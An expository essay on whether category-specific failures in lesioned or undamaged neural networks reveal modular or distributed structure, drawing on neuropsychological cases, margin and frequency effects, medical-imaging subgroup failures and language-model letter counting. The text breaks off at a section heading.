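# Whether category-specific failures in neural networks reveal modular or distributed internal structure

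## Modules, shared representations and the failures at issue

A category-specific failure in a neural network is much worse performance on one class of inputs than on others. Suppose an image-recognition network names 95 of 100 tools correctly but only 40 of 100 animals. The network may have machinery specifically for animals that is faulty. Or it may use a single system for both tools and animals that works less well for animals, perhaps because animals look more like one another or because the training pictures included fewer of them. Both explanations fit the two scores equally well. Neuropsychologists face the same choice when a brain-damaged patient can name a hammer but not a horse, and much of the reasoning people now apply to artificial networks comes from arguments about such patients.

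### Units, weights and lesions

A neural network consists of many simple computing units, each of which produces one number, its activation, for every input. (In a language model, it produces one for every token, which is a word or piece of a word.) The unit multiplies each incoming activation by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple fixed function, often one that turns negative sums into zero. The units are arranged in layers. In an image classifier, the first layer takes in the pixels, each later layer takes in the activations of the layer before, and the last layer has one unit for each possible answer. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps until most of the answers are right. Designers don't choose what units in the middle layers respond to, so researchers have to find out by experiment.

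The simplest way for a network to represent things would be to have one unit for each. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, called this a local representation and contrasted it with a distributed one, in which each item is a pattern of activity over many units and each unit takes part in many items. A distributed code has no separate place for "hammer", because the weights that recreate the hammer pattern also help to recreate the patterns for saws and spaniels. A network can still have modules if it uses distributed codes. Hinton and his co-authors expected separate modules for things as different as mental images and sentence structures, with distributed codes inside each one, an arrangement they described as "local at a global scale but global at a local scale". Whether a network is modular therefore depends on the scale at which it is examined. For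 example, animals and tools could share everything within a module that has nothing to do with reading printed words.

A lesion, or ablation, removes part of a trained network, or overwrites its activity, to see what fails. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) uses a simple version: set to zero every weight into or out of a chosen group of units, then compute for each class

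drop in accuracy = accuracy before the lesion − accuracy after the lesion.

If a lesion lowers accuracy on animals from 95% to 50% and on tools from 95% to 90%, the drops are 45 and 5 points. The paper uses the range of these drops, here 40 points, to measure how closely a group of units is tied to particular classes.

Two lesions can do similar amounts of damage overall but differ in what they damage. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) compared lesions to attention, which carries information between positions in a text, with lesions to feed-forward layers, which process each position by itself. The researchers scored the output for symptoms modelled on aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. At least one symptom appeared in 59.4% of responses after feed-forward lesions and 56.8% after attention lesions. The mix of symptoms differed more, with semantic errors,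 repetition loops and off-topic answers more common after feed-forward damage. These are kinds of error rather than classes of input, but the same distinction applies to failures on animals or tools. The pattern of damage may be evidence about a network's structure, but the overall amount reveals little about it.

### Four possible structures

Four simple arrangements, or mixtures of them, cover most of what the network with the animal problem could look like inside.

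A network could have separate units for each category. Removing the animal units would then abolish animal naming and leave tool naming intact, and removing the tool units would do the opposite. The animal units would still form a separate set if they were scattered through a layer. A researcher who removed units at random would hit both sets and see both categories decline.

The network could instead use the same units for both categories but give each category its own direction, a weighted combination of units that carries one piece of information. Suppose there are two units, whose activations can be negative, and every animal produces the activations (1, 1) and every tool (1, −1). A later unit that adds the two numbers gets 2 for an animal and 0 for a tool, while one that subtracts the second from the first gets 0 for an animal and 2 for a tool. Hinton and colleagues note that perpendicular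 patterns like these completely prevent interference between stored items. If the first unit is silenced, the animal pattern becomes (0, 1) and the tool pattern (0, −1). Each detector's signal for its own category falls from 2 to 1, and it now also gets −1 from the other category. The lesion has damaged both categories equally, even though the network represented them separately. To expose that separation, a researcher would have to remove one category's direction, for example by subtracting whatever part of the activity lies along (1, 1). This reduces every animal pattern to (0, 0) and leaves every tool pattern unchanged.

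A third possibility is that the categories share units but rely on them to different degrees. Some units may matter more for animals and others more for tools, so removing the first group would impair performance on animals most but also impair performance on tools. Alternatively, every unit may matter equally to both categories, which differ only in how many units they need. If a layer has 100 interchangeable units, and a correct answer takes 80 working units for an animal but 40 for a tool, removing any 30 makes the network fail on animals but not on tools. Removing any 70 makes it fail on both. No choice of units will make tools fail first. The selective loss of animals in this case is a resource artefact, meaning that it arises because the two categories need different amounts of one shared resource.

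Under full sharing, every category depends equally on every unit, so a lesion lowers performance on all of them together. Hinton and colleagues trained a small network that comes close to this. It linked 20 three-letter words to patterns of meaning through 20 intermediate units, and after long training it was right 99.9% of the time. Removing any one intermediate unit typically raised the error rate slightly for several words, rather than making the network lose one word entirely. In 10,000 tests with a unit missing, the network failed 140 times, and in 83 of those it produced the exact meaning of another word.

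Even in a network with shared representations, the pattern of loss depends partly on whether the network is retrained after damage. *Revisiting the Role of Relearning in Semantic Dementia* (2025) simulated semantic dementia, a disease that gradually destroys knowledge of meanings, by deleting neurons from the hidden layer of a linear network. Without retraining, the network lost knowledge at every level of the hierarchy at once, from broad categories to fine detail. With retraining, fine detail disappeared after fewer deletions than broad categories did, and features that had appeared less often in training disappeared sooner. Relearning can therefore make the loss in a shared network look ordered and selective, which is one reason to record whether a lesioned network has had any further training.

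Three of the arrangements can be roughly ordered by how much is shared, from separate units to unequal reliance to full sharing. Separate directions do not fit in this order, because whether they appear modular or distributed depends on what the experimenter removes.

### The patients of 1984

The clinical evidence that started the modern debate came from four people recovering from herpes simplex encephalitis, a viral infection that had damaged the temporal lobes on both sides of the brain. In *Category Specific Semantic Impairments*, Warrington and Shallice (1984) asked two of them, J.B.R. and S.B.Y., to identify 48 coloured pictures of animals and plants and 48 of inanimate objects. J.B.R. identified 6% of the living things and 90% of the objects. S.B.Y. identified none of the living things and 75% of the objects. Both showed the same pattern when asked to define spoken names. J.B.R. could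 define a briefcase or a compass quite well, but he had no answer for "parrot" and answered "unusual" for "ostrich". The other two patients spoke too little to give definitions, so Warrington and Shallice had them match a spoken word to one of five pictures. Both did better with objects than with animals or foods, though the gap was small for one of them, I.N.G., who scored 97% on objects, 80% on animals and 85% on foods.

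The pictures and words used to test J.B.R. did not differ significantly between categories in how often their names occur in the language, and he also identified food badly, though food is familiar. This counts against the simple explanation that people see ostriches less often than briefcases. Funnell and De Mornay Davies (1996), in *JBR*, still retested him twelve years later to see whether the familiarity of the concepts could account for his disorder. By 2009, more than a hundred cases had been reported, most of them worse on living things. Mahon and Caramazza (2009), in *Concepts and Categories*, accept that familiarity and visual complexity often differ between categories when researchers don't control for them, but point to clear cases in which researchers did.

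J.B.R. is a case of single dissociation, in which damage impairs one category much more than another. Mahon and Caramazza state the principle that if one process can fail while another survives, the failed process plays no causal part in the surviving one. By this principle, J.B.R.'s performance would show that whatever he had lost was not necessary for identifying objects. It would not show that the lost part served only living things, or that the two categories had separate mechanisms. A network with 100 interchangeable units could produce a similar gap.

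A double dissociation consists of two cases of damage, one impairing category A more than B and the other B more than A. Warrington and Rosaleen McCarthy had already described the opposite case in 1983, in a patient, V.E.R., who understood the names of foods, animals and plants but had trouble with the names of inanimate objects. Warrington and Shallice argued that the pair rules out both general task difficulty and the idea that some categories are simply more vulnerable to damage. Their argument is correct for the interchangeable-units network, in which animals always fail first. The pair less clearly rules out shared units that each contribute more to some categories than to others, and researchers have disputed ever since whether double dissociations prove modules at all. The original pair was also uneven because the evidence on V.E.R. concerned only spoken words, but later studies found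 double dissociations with the same test materials.

Both inferences also assume that brain damage impairs the mind along divisions already present in its normal organisation. The case report *Category-specific naming deficit following cerebral infarction* states this assumption explicitly. If the system reorganised itself after the injury, or if the damage created new divisions, the pattern of loss would be a misleading guide to the normal organisation.

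Failures may also follow different category boundaries from the ones the experimenter chose. J.B.R., tested on 26 categories of 12 words each, defined ten body parts but only two musical instruments, so his losses did not follow the boundary between living and non-living things. Warrington and Shallice suggested that living things depend more on knowledge of sensory qualities and objects more on knowledge of function; they did not propose an animal module.

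### What counts as a module

People who disagree about whether a system has modules sometimes mean different things by the word. Its best-known sense comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, whose book *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) listed nine typical features of modules, including speed, automatic operation, dedicated neural hardware and characteristic patterns of breakdown. He gave the most weight to informational encapsulation, which means that a module cannot draw on information stored elsewhere in the system while it works. Visual illusions are the usual example, since two equal lines can still look unequal after the viewer has measured them. Fodor's modules are also innate, developing on a largely fixed schedule rather than through learning.

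*Modularity and cognition* (Coltheart, 1999) proposed a looser definition, in which a system is modular if and only if it is domain-specific, meaning roughly that it deals with one restricted kind of subject matter. Experiments would then determine whether it is also innate or encapsulated. Others have loosened the definition further. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009), the philosopher Peter Carruthers came to require little more than that the system can be selectively damaged and that other systems cannot inspect its inner workings, while Barrett and Kurzban count any functionally specialised mechanism as a module.

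Fodor's full list of criteria fits trained networks poorly. Requiring innateness would exclude almost everything of interest, because the weights that separate animals from tools are learned. Lesions also do not test encapsulation. A definition closer to what lesions measure is that a module is a set of components necessary for processing one kind of input and largely unnecessary for others. This differs from Coltheart's domain specificity in a way that matters for experiments. A group of units that responds only to animals is domain-specific, but it is not a module under this definition if the network can still name animals without it.

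Modularity on this definition comes in degrees, because "needs" and "largely" are both matters of degree. A lesion that causes drops of 45 points for animals and 5 for tools is good evidence of a module, while drops of 45 and 40 are poor evidence, and there is no natural threshold between them. *Modularity in Cognition* quotes Fodor as holding that modularity "ought to admit of degrees", and he required only that a system have most of the features he listed to some interesting extent. Whether a set of units looks like a module can also depend on which categories are compared. Researchers once took the fusiform face area, a region of the human brain, to be dedicated to faces, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence that it also takes part in perceiving cars and birds. Similarly, units that look like an animal module when animals are compared with tools might look much less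 like one when animals are compared with vehicles or faces.

The definition must also require a module to matter more to its category than an equal number of other units would. Otherwise, any 30 units in the layer of 100 interchangeable units would count as a module for animals, because removing them would impair performance on animals but not on tools.

### Intact and damaged networks

The network described at the start of this section named animals badly after training, without any lesion. Such a failure supports weaker conclusions about structure than one caused by a lesion.

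Healthy people have category gaps too. Warrington and Shallice gave their 26-category test to a man of J.B.R.'s age and occupation, who defined all 12 musical instruments but only 6 of the 12 metals. Nobody would conclude that he had a damaged metal module. Metals are hard to define beyond saying that they are metals, which is roughly how Warrington and Shallice explained the result. A gap in healthy people can even reverse depending on the pictures. *Neuropsychological evidence for the temporal dynamics of category-specific naming* (Panis, Torfs and colleagues, 2017) reviews experiments in which healthy observers named complete line drawings of man-made objects faster than those of natural ones, but did better with natural objects when the outlines were fragmented. The paper discusses the explanation that natural objects resemble one another, which helps viewers assemble the fragments into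 a whole shape but then makes it harder to decide which animal the shape belongs to. The same visual system produces both results, so neither shows which parts the system has.

An intact failure is thus evidence about how well a whole system handles a set of inputs, and it is compatible with all four structures. Even if the network had an animal module, the fault might lie elsewhere, for instance in earlier layers that lose the texture of fur.

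A lesion lets us compare the same network on the same pictures before and after units are removed. Whatever made animals hard to begin with was there both times, so the change in the scores must come from the removal. This supports the causal claim that, under this kind of lesion, animal naming in this network depends on the missing units more than tool naming does. However, subtracting the earlier score does not make the comparison entirely fair. If the network originally got many animal pictures right by a small margin and the tools by a large one, a small general disturbance would cause more errors on animals than on tools.

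Warrington and Shallice had no scores from before J.B.R.'s illness, so they estimated what he should have scored in each category from his results on other words of similar frequency, with the healthy man as a second check. With an artificial network, a researcher can measure the scores before damaging it, and can then lesion as many undamaged copies as needed.

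## Checking that a failure is confined to one category

Before asking what a failure reveals about a network's structure, a researcher has to show that it depends on the category and not on something correlated with it, such as how often the items appeared in training or how similar they look. The first step is to check the test itself.

### Chance, ceiling and biased answers

A score of 60% is good on a test with a hundred possible answers and poor on a test with two. If a network guesses at random whenever it fails to recognise an item, then

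share recognised = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance),

where chance is the accuracy of pure guessing. Suppose a network picks the right animal out of five pictures 60% of the time, and the right tool out of two pictures also 60% of the time. It recognises half of the animals, (0.6 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2), but only a fifth of the tools, (0.6 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5). The equal scores conceal a large gap.

Scores are also uninformative near either end of the scale. A category already at chance has almost no room to fall, and a category at 100% may be close to producing errors or far from it. Seijdel, Scholte and de Haan (2021), in *Visual features drive the category-specific impairments on categorization tasks*, trained image classifiers of different depths to sort photographs of scenes, or of objects, into natural and man-made. Networks with 10, 18 and 34 layers were almost perfect on everything. A network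 with only 6 layers did slightly worse on man-made scenes and on natural objects, which suggests that those pictures were harder to classify, a difference that the deeper networks' scores did not show.

A damaged network may also give the same answer to everything. The 10-layer network has four blocks of layers, and when Seijdel and her co-authors removed one of the first three, it generally put all the images in a single category. That category varied between copies trained from different random starting points. Such a network gets nearly everything right in one category and nearly everything wrong in the other, which looks like a category-specific failure even though the network can no longer tell the categories apart. This can't be seen from accuracy by category alone, but a table of the network's answer to each item shows it.

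### Margins and thresholds

A network outputs numbers, so the experimenter needs a rule for scoring answers as right or wrong. The rule may require the correct output to pass a threshold, or only to exceed the outputs for all the other answers. Under either rule, each item has a margin, which is the distance between its output and the point where the answer would become wrong. Accuracy doesn't measure this margin, but the effect of damage depends heavily on it.

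In an invented example, an output counts as correct if it is above 2.2, and a network produces 6.0 for items in category A and 3.0 for items in category B, all correct. If all the weights into the output units are scaled to 60% of their size, the outputs fall to 3.6 and 1.8, so the network still gets every A item right but gets every B item wrong. This happens even though the damage was uniform and no part of the network is specific to B. Scaling the weights to anything between about 37% and 73% of their size would have the same result. With milder damage the network would still get both categories right, and with more severe damage it would fail on both.

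The raw outputs are a better guide than accuracy here, but the result depends on how the change is measured. Both fell by 40%, which correctly suggests equal damage, but A fell by 2.4 and B by only 1.2, which wrongly suggests that A was damaged more. Proportional changes are appropriate when damage shrinks every signal, and absolute changes when it adds noise of the same size to every signal. If it's unclear which kind of damage a lesion resembles, it is safest to report both measures.

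The same effect appears in large modern networks. Engineers often quantize a model, which means storing its weights with fewer digits so that it runs more cheaply. The rounding disturbs weights throughout the network and is not aimed at any category. Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, studied this in reward models, which score candidate answers so that the better one can win. The margin m is the difference between two answers' scores. If rounding adds bell-curve noise with standard deviation σ to that difference, the probability that the preference flips is

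P(flip) = Φ(−|m|/σ),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve lying below x. A comparison with a margin of one σ flips about 16% of the time, and one with a margin of three σ about 0.1% of the time. Across 30 combinations of model and rounding method, between 88.9% and 100% of the flips had margins below two σ. The formula overestimated the overall number of flips in all 30, so it is better at identifying vulnerable items than at predicting how many will change.

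These flips could easily be mistaken for a category-specific failure. In a model with a billion parameters, 12–13% of preferences changed on adversarial comparisons, which include a tempting wrong answer, against a few percent on easy chat. The adversarial comparisons are hard cases, so a separate mechanism for them isn't needed to explain the difference. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) describes a similar case in a compressed model that chooses between options. Only 4% of the items in the model's own family had margins below one, against 59% in public test sets, and this accounted for much of the difference in how many decisions changed. Some of the compression removed whole layers, which is closer to a lesion than rounding is. Small margins still identified the items that flipped, although a simple linear formula greatly overestimated their number.

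Selective loss of a behaviour can arise in the same way. *QuantiBias* (2026) reports language models that kept refusing as their numerical precision was reduced, while their open-ended answers became more biased. It attributes the difference to decision margins, which were wide for refusal and narrow for the biased continuations.

Net accuracy can also hide most of the damage, because newly right answers offset newly wrong ones. In one of the reward models that Shewale and colleagues tested, rounding changed 119 of 2,985 preferences, but 60 became wrong and 59 became right, so accuracy fell by only 0.03 percentage points. More answers are likely to change in categories where a network was already weak. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) found that compression changed a larger share of a language model's wrong answers than of its right ones, because the wrong ones tended to have a smaller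 gap between the top two options. It is therefore worth counting how many answers in each category became wrong and how many became right.

Comparing a lesioned network's errors with those it made before the lesion is a further check. A small disturbance usually promotes the answer that was already in second place. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026), a study of quantized language models acting as agents, found that rounding mostly multiplied failures the models already made occasionally, and only 0.18% were new. If a lesioned network's errors on animals are errors it already made occasionally, thin margins between its first and second answers are a plausible explanation. Many errors of a new kind would make that explanation less likely.

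### Frequency and regularity

Margins differ between categories largely because of training. Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, illustrates this with a network that learnt to pronounce written words. Further practice on "dint" reduced its error on "tint", because the two words need similar weight changes. Practice on "pint", which has a different vowel sound, increased the error on "tint", and practice on "comb" made little difference. Practice on one item that follows a common rule therefore improves performance on others that follow it, while practice on exceptions works against the rule, and exceptions have to be learnt through their own repetitions. Frequent items get more repetitions, so regularity and frequency both speed up learning and leave an item with a larger margin when training stops.

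Bullinaria tested what this means for damage in a network with 10 input units, 100 hidden units and 10 output units. He used far more hidden units than the task required because in a small network the loss of one unit can produce a gap in either direction. The network learnt two sets of 100 regular items, whose outputs were the input bits rearranged, and two sets of 10 irregular items, whose outputs were random. One regular set and one irregular set appeared 20 times as often as the other two. An output counted as correct if the total input to its unit was above 2.2 for a target of 1 or below −2.2 for a target of 0, which corresponds to an activation above 0.9 or below 0.1.

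Regular items passed the threshold before irregular ones of the same frequency, and frequent items passed it before rare ones of the same regularity. Bullinaria then removed increasing numbers of connections at random, and the network lost the items in reverse order, starting with those it had learnt last. Removing hidden units or shrinking all the weights gave similar results. Adding random noise made the outputs move randomly instead of drifting towards zero, but the items that started nearest the threshold still tended to cross it first.

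Later studies found a related pattern in larger networks, though the forgetting came from further training, not lesions. Hacohen and Tuytelaars (2024), in *Forgetting Order of Continual Learning*, report a strong correlation in image classifiers, which rarely forgot examples they had learnt early when trained on new data. *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models* (2024) found the correlation consistent but modest in language models. A researcher who has saved copies of a network from different stages of training can at least check which category it learnt first. If it learnt tools first, general damage will probably impair its performance on animals more.

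One well-known model seemed to contradict this. In *Constraints on Plasticity in a Connectionist Model of the English Past Tense* (1993), Marchman trained networks to turn verb stems into past tenses and lesioned them before and during training. Learning of regular verbs such as "walk" became increasingly vulnerable to injury, while the networks learnt irregular verbs such as "go" quickly and kept them relatively well. Bullinaria traced the reversal to frequency, since Marchman had presented irregular verbs up to 15 times as often as regular ones. When irregular items were 20 times as frequent as regular ones in his own network, they were also quicker to learn and harder to destroy. Marchman's results may also have arisen partly because her networks went on learning after the damage, which tends to favour items that are quick to learn, and because they had only 45 hidden units between 45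 inputs and 60 outputs.

Bullinaria objects to calling Marchman's result a regularity effect, but the two agree that it does not require separate mechanisms. Marchman argued against interpreting the damage as destroying a past-tense rule and sparing a memory for exceptions. She attributed the gap between regular and irregular verbs to a general loss of the network's ability to handle two competing kinds of mapping with one mechanism.

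Regularity and frequency are hard to separate in real language because irregular words tend to disappear or become regular unless people use them often. A comparison of regular and irregular verbs will therefore usually also compare rare verbs with frequent ones. Researchers can count how often each word appears in a network's training data, but they don't know exactly how often a human patient has encountered it.

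### Performance curves that cross

In the resource artefact described earlier, with 100 interchangeable units, animals always failed first. If two categories that share a resource decline at different rates as it shrinks, the direction of the gap can instead depend on how much damage there is. These invented scores show how:

| Shared resource left | Category A correct | Category B correct |
|---|---|---|
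| 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 80% | 95% | 80% |
| 60% | 85% | 65% |
| 40% | 30% | 50% |
| 20% | 5% | 30% |

Performance on B declines steadily, while performance on A holds up well at first and then collapses, so the curves cross somewhere between 60% and 40%. A researcher who reduced the resource to 60% in one copy of the network and to 40% in another would find B worse in the first copy and A worse in the second. Both copies lost part of the same resource, yet the result looks like a double dissociation.

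The warning sign in the table is that the copy with 60% left scores higher on both categories (85 against 30, and 65 against 50). This must happen if both categories depend on one resource and losing some of it improves neither. If one copy were better at A and the other better at B, different amounts of a single resource could not explain the result.

Testing at several levels of damage is more informative than comparing two copies, because it traces both curves. A single level could fall on either side of the crossing, or so close to it that the categories seem equally affected. If the gap changes direction as the same kind of damage increases, a resource artefact is the most obvious explanation. If the gap keeps its direction, there is no crossing in the range tested, but thin margins could still explain the gap, since B always fails first in the example with outputs of 6.0 and 3.0.

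Bullinaria produced a real crossing by training the same kind of network on 200 regular and 20 irregular items and varying their relative frequency. When each irregular item appeared about 30 times as often as each regular one, light damage mostly destroyed performance on regular items, and heavier damage mostly on irregular ones. Performance fell at different rates depending on whether he removed hidden units or connections. By combining the two kinds of lesion, he could make one damaged copy better at regular items and another better at irregular ones. The check on which copy scores higher is therefore reliable only when both copies have the same kind of damage.

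### A patient whose deficit changed direction

The case of M.S. suggests that an apparent category deficit can depend on visual features. He contracted herpes encephalitis in 1970 and lost most of the underside of both temporal lobes. He did worse than healthy people at listing living things but better at listing non-living ones, and he also had difficulty with living things in tests of recognition and mental imagery.

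Seijdel and colleagues gave M.S. two sorting tasks with two response buttons each. In one, he judged whether scenes were natural or man-made, with 80 photographs of each kind. In the other, he judged whether objects were animate or inanimate, with ten pictures each of dogs, cats, butterflies, flies, cars, buses, cabinets and chairs. He was better at man-made objects than natural ones (p = 0.016), as his history would suggest, but better at natural scenes than man-made ones (p = 0.007). To test these gaps, the researchers shuffled the category labels 5,000 times and counted how often a gap at least as large appeared by chance.

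They then removed the last block of layers from the 10-layer network, which had scored above 95% in every condition. Its accuracy fell on man-made scenes and natural objects (both p < 0.001), the same two categories in which M.S. was impaired. The network had been trained only to label pictures, with no other information about animals or furniture, so the researchers concluded that visual properties largely determined which category suffered. The lesioned network also made more errors on the scenes that M.S. had got wrong, but this overlap was not statistically significant for objects.

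The reversal makes a general deficit for natural things unlikely. It is weaker evidence against a deficit for living things, because most natural scenes are not pictures of animals. M.S.'s errors with objects are stronger evidence against that deficit, because they were mostly on insects rather than on animals as a group. The lesioned network also did badly on mammals, so it resembled him only partly.

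A bias toward one answer could also explain both sets of results. With two buttons, a tendency to press "natural" raises accuracy on natural scenes and lowers it on man-made ones. The lesioned network became slightly better at natural scenes (p = 0.023), which is consistent with such a bias. The researchers note that they had not matched the pictures for complexity, viewpoint or typicality, and that they cannot identify the visual properties responsible.

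### Matching and regression

The most direct remedy is to compare animals and tools that appeared equally often in training, are equally complex and are equally easy to confuse with similar items, and check whether the gap remains. *Category-specific visual agnosia* (2003) shows that variables such as familiarity and visual complexity could alone make a connectionist model recognise some categories better than others. Matching for resemblance matters too, because Glyn Humphreys and colleagues used the resemblance among natural objects to explain deficits for them, as Gerlach (2017) recounts in *Normal and abnormal category-effects in visual object recognition*.

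Margins are the most useful thing to match before a lesion experiment. In the example with a threshold of 2.2, the researcher would look for items in B that also have outputs near 6.0. If the lesioned network handles these as well as it handles the items in A, the original gap came from the difference in margins. If it still fails on them, the lesion has affected something that B depends on more. Matching on margins would be a mistake when studying an undamaged network, because the small margins are the failure that needs explaining and matching would remove it.

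Matching discards items, and sometimes leaves too few. Regression keeps them all and estimates how much each variable contributes. *Prune Responsibly* (2020) did this for pruning, which shrinks a network by permanently deleting some of its weights. The study modelled each class's accuracy after pruning from its accuracy before, its frequency in the training data and its complexity. Rare and complex classes lost the most, even after allowing for their original accuracy. To test for a category effect, one could add a final term:

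accuracy after = a + b × accuracy before + c × frequency + d × complexity + e × category,

where category is 1 for animals and 0 for tools. If e is close to zero, the other variables account for the gap.

A value of e well away from zero is harder to interpret, because the equation may omit an important factor. In *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022) attribute unequal damage between groups partly to the groups' distance from the decision boundary (a margin) and partly to gradient norms, which measure how sharply a group's error changes when the weights change. Accuracy before pruning captures neither fully. The equation also assumes linear effects, but a threshold makes accuracy collapse suddenly, so raw outputs may work better than accuracy. And if every animal in the test looks more like its neighbours than any tool does, the researcher needs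 different pictures, because neither regression nor matching can separate the effect of similarity from the effect of being an animal.

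## Finding why an undamaged network fails on one category

If a sound test still shows a gap between animals and tools, a researcher can look for the cause by changing one thing at a time and checking whether performance on animals improves. Six causes are worth checking. The training set may have contained too few animals, or many with wrong labels. The input format may hide information the task requires. The network may rely on a cue that the failing items lack, such as a grassy background. Its inner layers may respond so similarly to different animals that later layers can't tell them apart. The input may also activate another concept that interferes with the answer. Or the network may have a method that works but use it only on some inputs.

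| Cause | Can the answer be decoded from inner layers? | What to change | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few or mislabelled examples | Often poorly | Add correctly labelled examples and retrain | The gap closes, and extra examples of other categories do not close it |
| Input encoding hides the information | Poorly, at least in early layers | Re-encode the input and keep the training data the same | Errors fall on tasks that need the hidden information |
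| Missing cue | Poorly when the cue is absent | Add the cue to failing items, or remove it from successful ones | Scores follow the cue |
| Representations too close together | Better in early layers than in late ones | Retrain the last layer alone, then all layers | Only retraining all the layers helps |
| Interference from another concept | Usually well | Suppress the units that respond to the other concept | The right answer returns, and suppressing equally many other units does not bring it back |
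| Working method not engaged | Usually well | Transplant activations from a successful input, or retrain briefly | Performance recovers quickly, including on items outside the retraining set |

Researchers decode an answer by training a small separate classifier, called a probe, to predict it from one layer's activations. If the probe succeeds on new inputs, that layer contains the information. They transplant activations by recording them while the network processes an input it gets right, then pasting them into the same place while it processes an input it gets wrong.

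The causes can occur together, and one can produce another. For instance, having too few animal pictures in the training data may be why the network never learnt to tell a horse from a donkey.

### Hidden subclasses in medical images

A label such as "abnormal" can cover several visibly different conditions, and a good average can hide poor performance on one of them. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) links such failures to rarity, inaccurate labels, subtle visual features and misleading cues. It measures performance mainly by AUC, the probability that the network scores a randomly chosen diseased image higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect performance gives 1.

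One example is a network trained to detect pneumothorax, a leak of air into the space around the lung. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest drain, a tube visible on an X-ray. A radiologist who reviewed the network's errors noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain. The researchers then labelled every pneumothorax in the test set as having a drain or not. The AUC was 0.94 with a drain and 0.77 without one, against 0.87 overall. Because 80% of the cases had drains, the overall figure mostly reflected patients whom doctors had already treated.

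The network probably used the drain as a cue. However, the two groups contained different patients, and cases without drains were rarer, so the missing cue may not explain the whole gap. Testing the same image before and after editing out the drain would show how much the drain contributes.

In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) added two artificial cues to chest X-rays, a fake hospital tag and bright vertical lines. They put each mark on diseased training images more often than on healthy ones, and tested the network on images in which the marks were equally common in both groups. As they raised the share of diseased training images with each mark from 60% to 80%, the gap in accuracy between images with and without the lines grew. The tag produced a much larger gap, which checking only the lines missed.

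They also looked for failures in unaltered X-rays, using an algorithm that grouped images by their visual features and the network's predictions. Some groups had accuracy below 60%, while most were around 90%. Sorting patients by sex, age and other recorded attributes did not reveal groups with accuracy that low. In skin-lesion photographs, one group of 721 benign and 17 malignant lesions had only 5% accuracy, so the network must have classed nearly all the benign ones as malignant. The method may exaggerate such gaps, since grouping images partly by prediction tends to put false alarms together. It may also miss some failures if it groups images by a network's inner activations, because, as *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) notes, training encourages networks to ignore variation that is irrelevant to the label, and some of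 that variation may lower performance.

Rarity alone does not reliably predict which subclass a network will fail on. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also examined X-rays of limbs and joints labelled normal or abnormal. Images with metal hardware made up only 11% of the cases but had an AUC of 0.98, while degenerative joint disease made up 43% and had an AUC of 0.76. The original labels were abnormal for only 60% of the degenerative cases, compared with 85% of those with hardware. Degenerative changes are also harder to see, so a researcher would have to correct the labels and retrain the network to find out how much the bad labels mattered.

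Subtle features can leave too little separation between categories inside the network. Suppose the activations for two equally common categories form bell curves with the same standard deviation σ, and their centres are a distance d apart. The best accuracy that any later layer can achieve is then

best accuracy = Φ(d / 2σ),

where Φ is again the share of a standard bell curve below the given value. If d is four σ, the best accuracy is about 98%; if d is one σ, it is about 69%. Adjusting the last layer can't improve on this limit, so the earlier layers have to change. Subtle hip fractures may be a case of this kind. A network in the Oakden-Rayner study detected 98.1% of all hip fractures but 90.0% of the subtle ones, although there were only 38 of these and rarity may have contributed.

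*Beyond Metadata* (2026) lists last-layer retraining as a way to improve performance on neglected subgroups. When this works, it indicates that the inner layers already separated the subgroup well enough and that the last layer was using their output badly.

### Letter counting

Language models became known for miscounting the r's in "strawberry", and the usual explanation is how their input is encoded. GPT-4 receives the word as the tokens "str", "aw" and "berry". Each token enters the network as a learned list of numbers that does not directly give its spelling. *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025) reports that GPT-4o often miscounted the r's in individual words when tested on 7,790 English words.

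In *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*, Rabe, Clymo and Dong (2026) tested this explanation by changing the encoding. They trained two versions of a language model with about 900 million parameters on the same text in the same order. In one version, the input for each token also included its first 16 bytes (for English, its letters) in order. This raised accuracy at counting letters from 12.6% to 27.4%, and at naming the letter in a given position from 10.3% to 16.2%. Neither version could spell words backwards. The encoding was therefore part of the problem, but the model with the added spelling information still got nearly three quarters of the counts wrong.

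Uzan and Pinter (2025) compared words that tokenizers split in different ways in *CharBench*. They tested seven models on strings of 4 to 10 characters, and the best, GPT-4o, counted a given letter correctly 89.45% of the time. The number of tokens in a word had almost no correlation with correct counting (−0.05 on average). The true count had a stronger correlation (−0.31), with models doing worse when the letter occurred more often. Tokens mattered more when models had to locate a letter, which was harder if it was inside a long token. These results do not contradict the experiment by Rabe and his co-authors, because every word in CharBench reached the models as tokens, so the correlations can't show how well the same models would count if they received letters.

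A bias toward small answers could also make models fail on higher counts. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, tested models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on 10,000 prompts, with correct answers split equally among 1, 2 and 3. Accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing. Qwen and Gemma base models mostly answered "1", while Llama models spread their answers almost evenly.

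Probes nevertheless recovered the correct count from the activations at the word's last token, with more than 80% accuracy in most layers. Datta and colleagues trained and tested the probes on different words, so the probes could not have memorised the answers. In the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the information became harder to decode by the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. The last layers then shifted probability towards the model's habitual answer. The researchers also transplanted the output of individual attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention layer, but found none that specialised in passing on letter counts. The information seemed to be spread thinly over many heads.

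Newer models usually answer the original "strawberry" question correctly. Rabe and his co-authors report that recent models still make mistakes on small variations of it, so a correct answer to the original is weak evidence that a model can count letters in general.

### Why a network may not use information it contains

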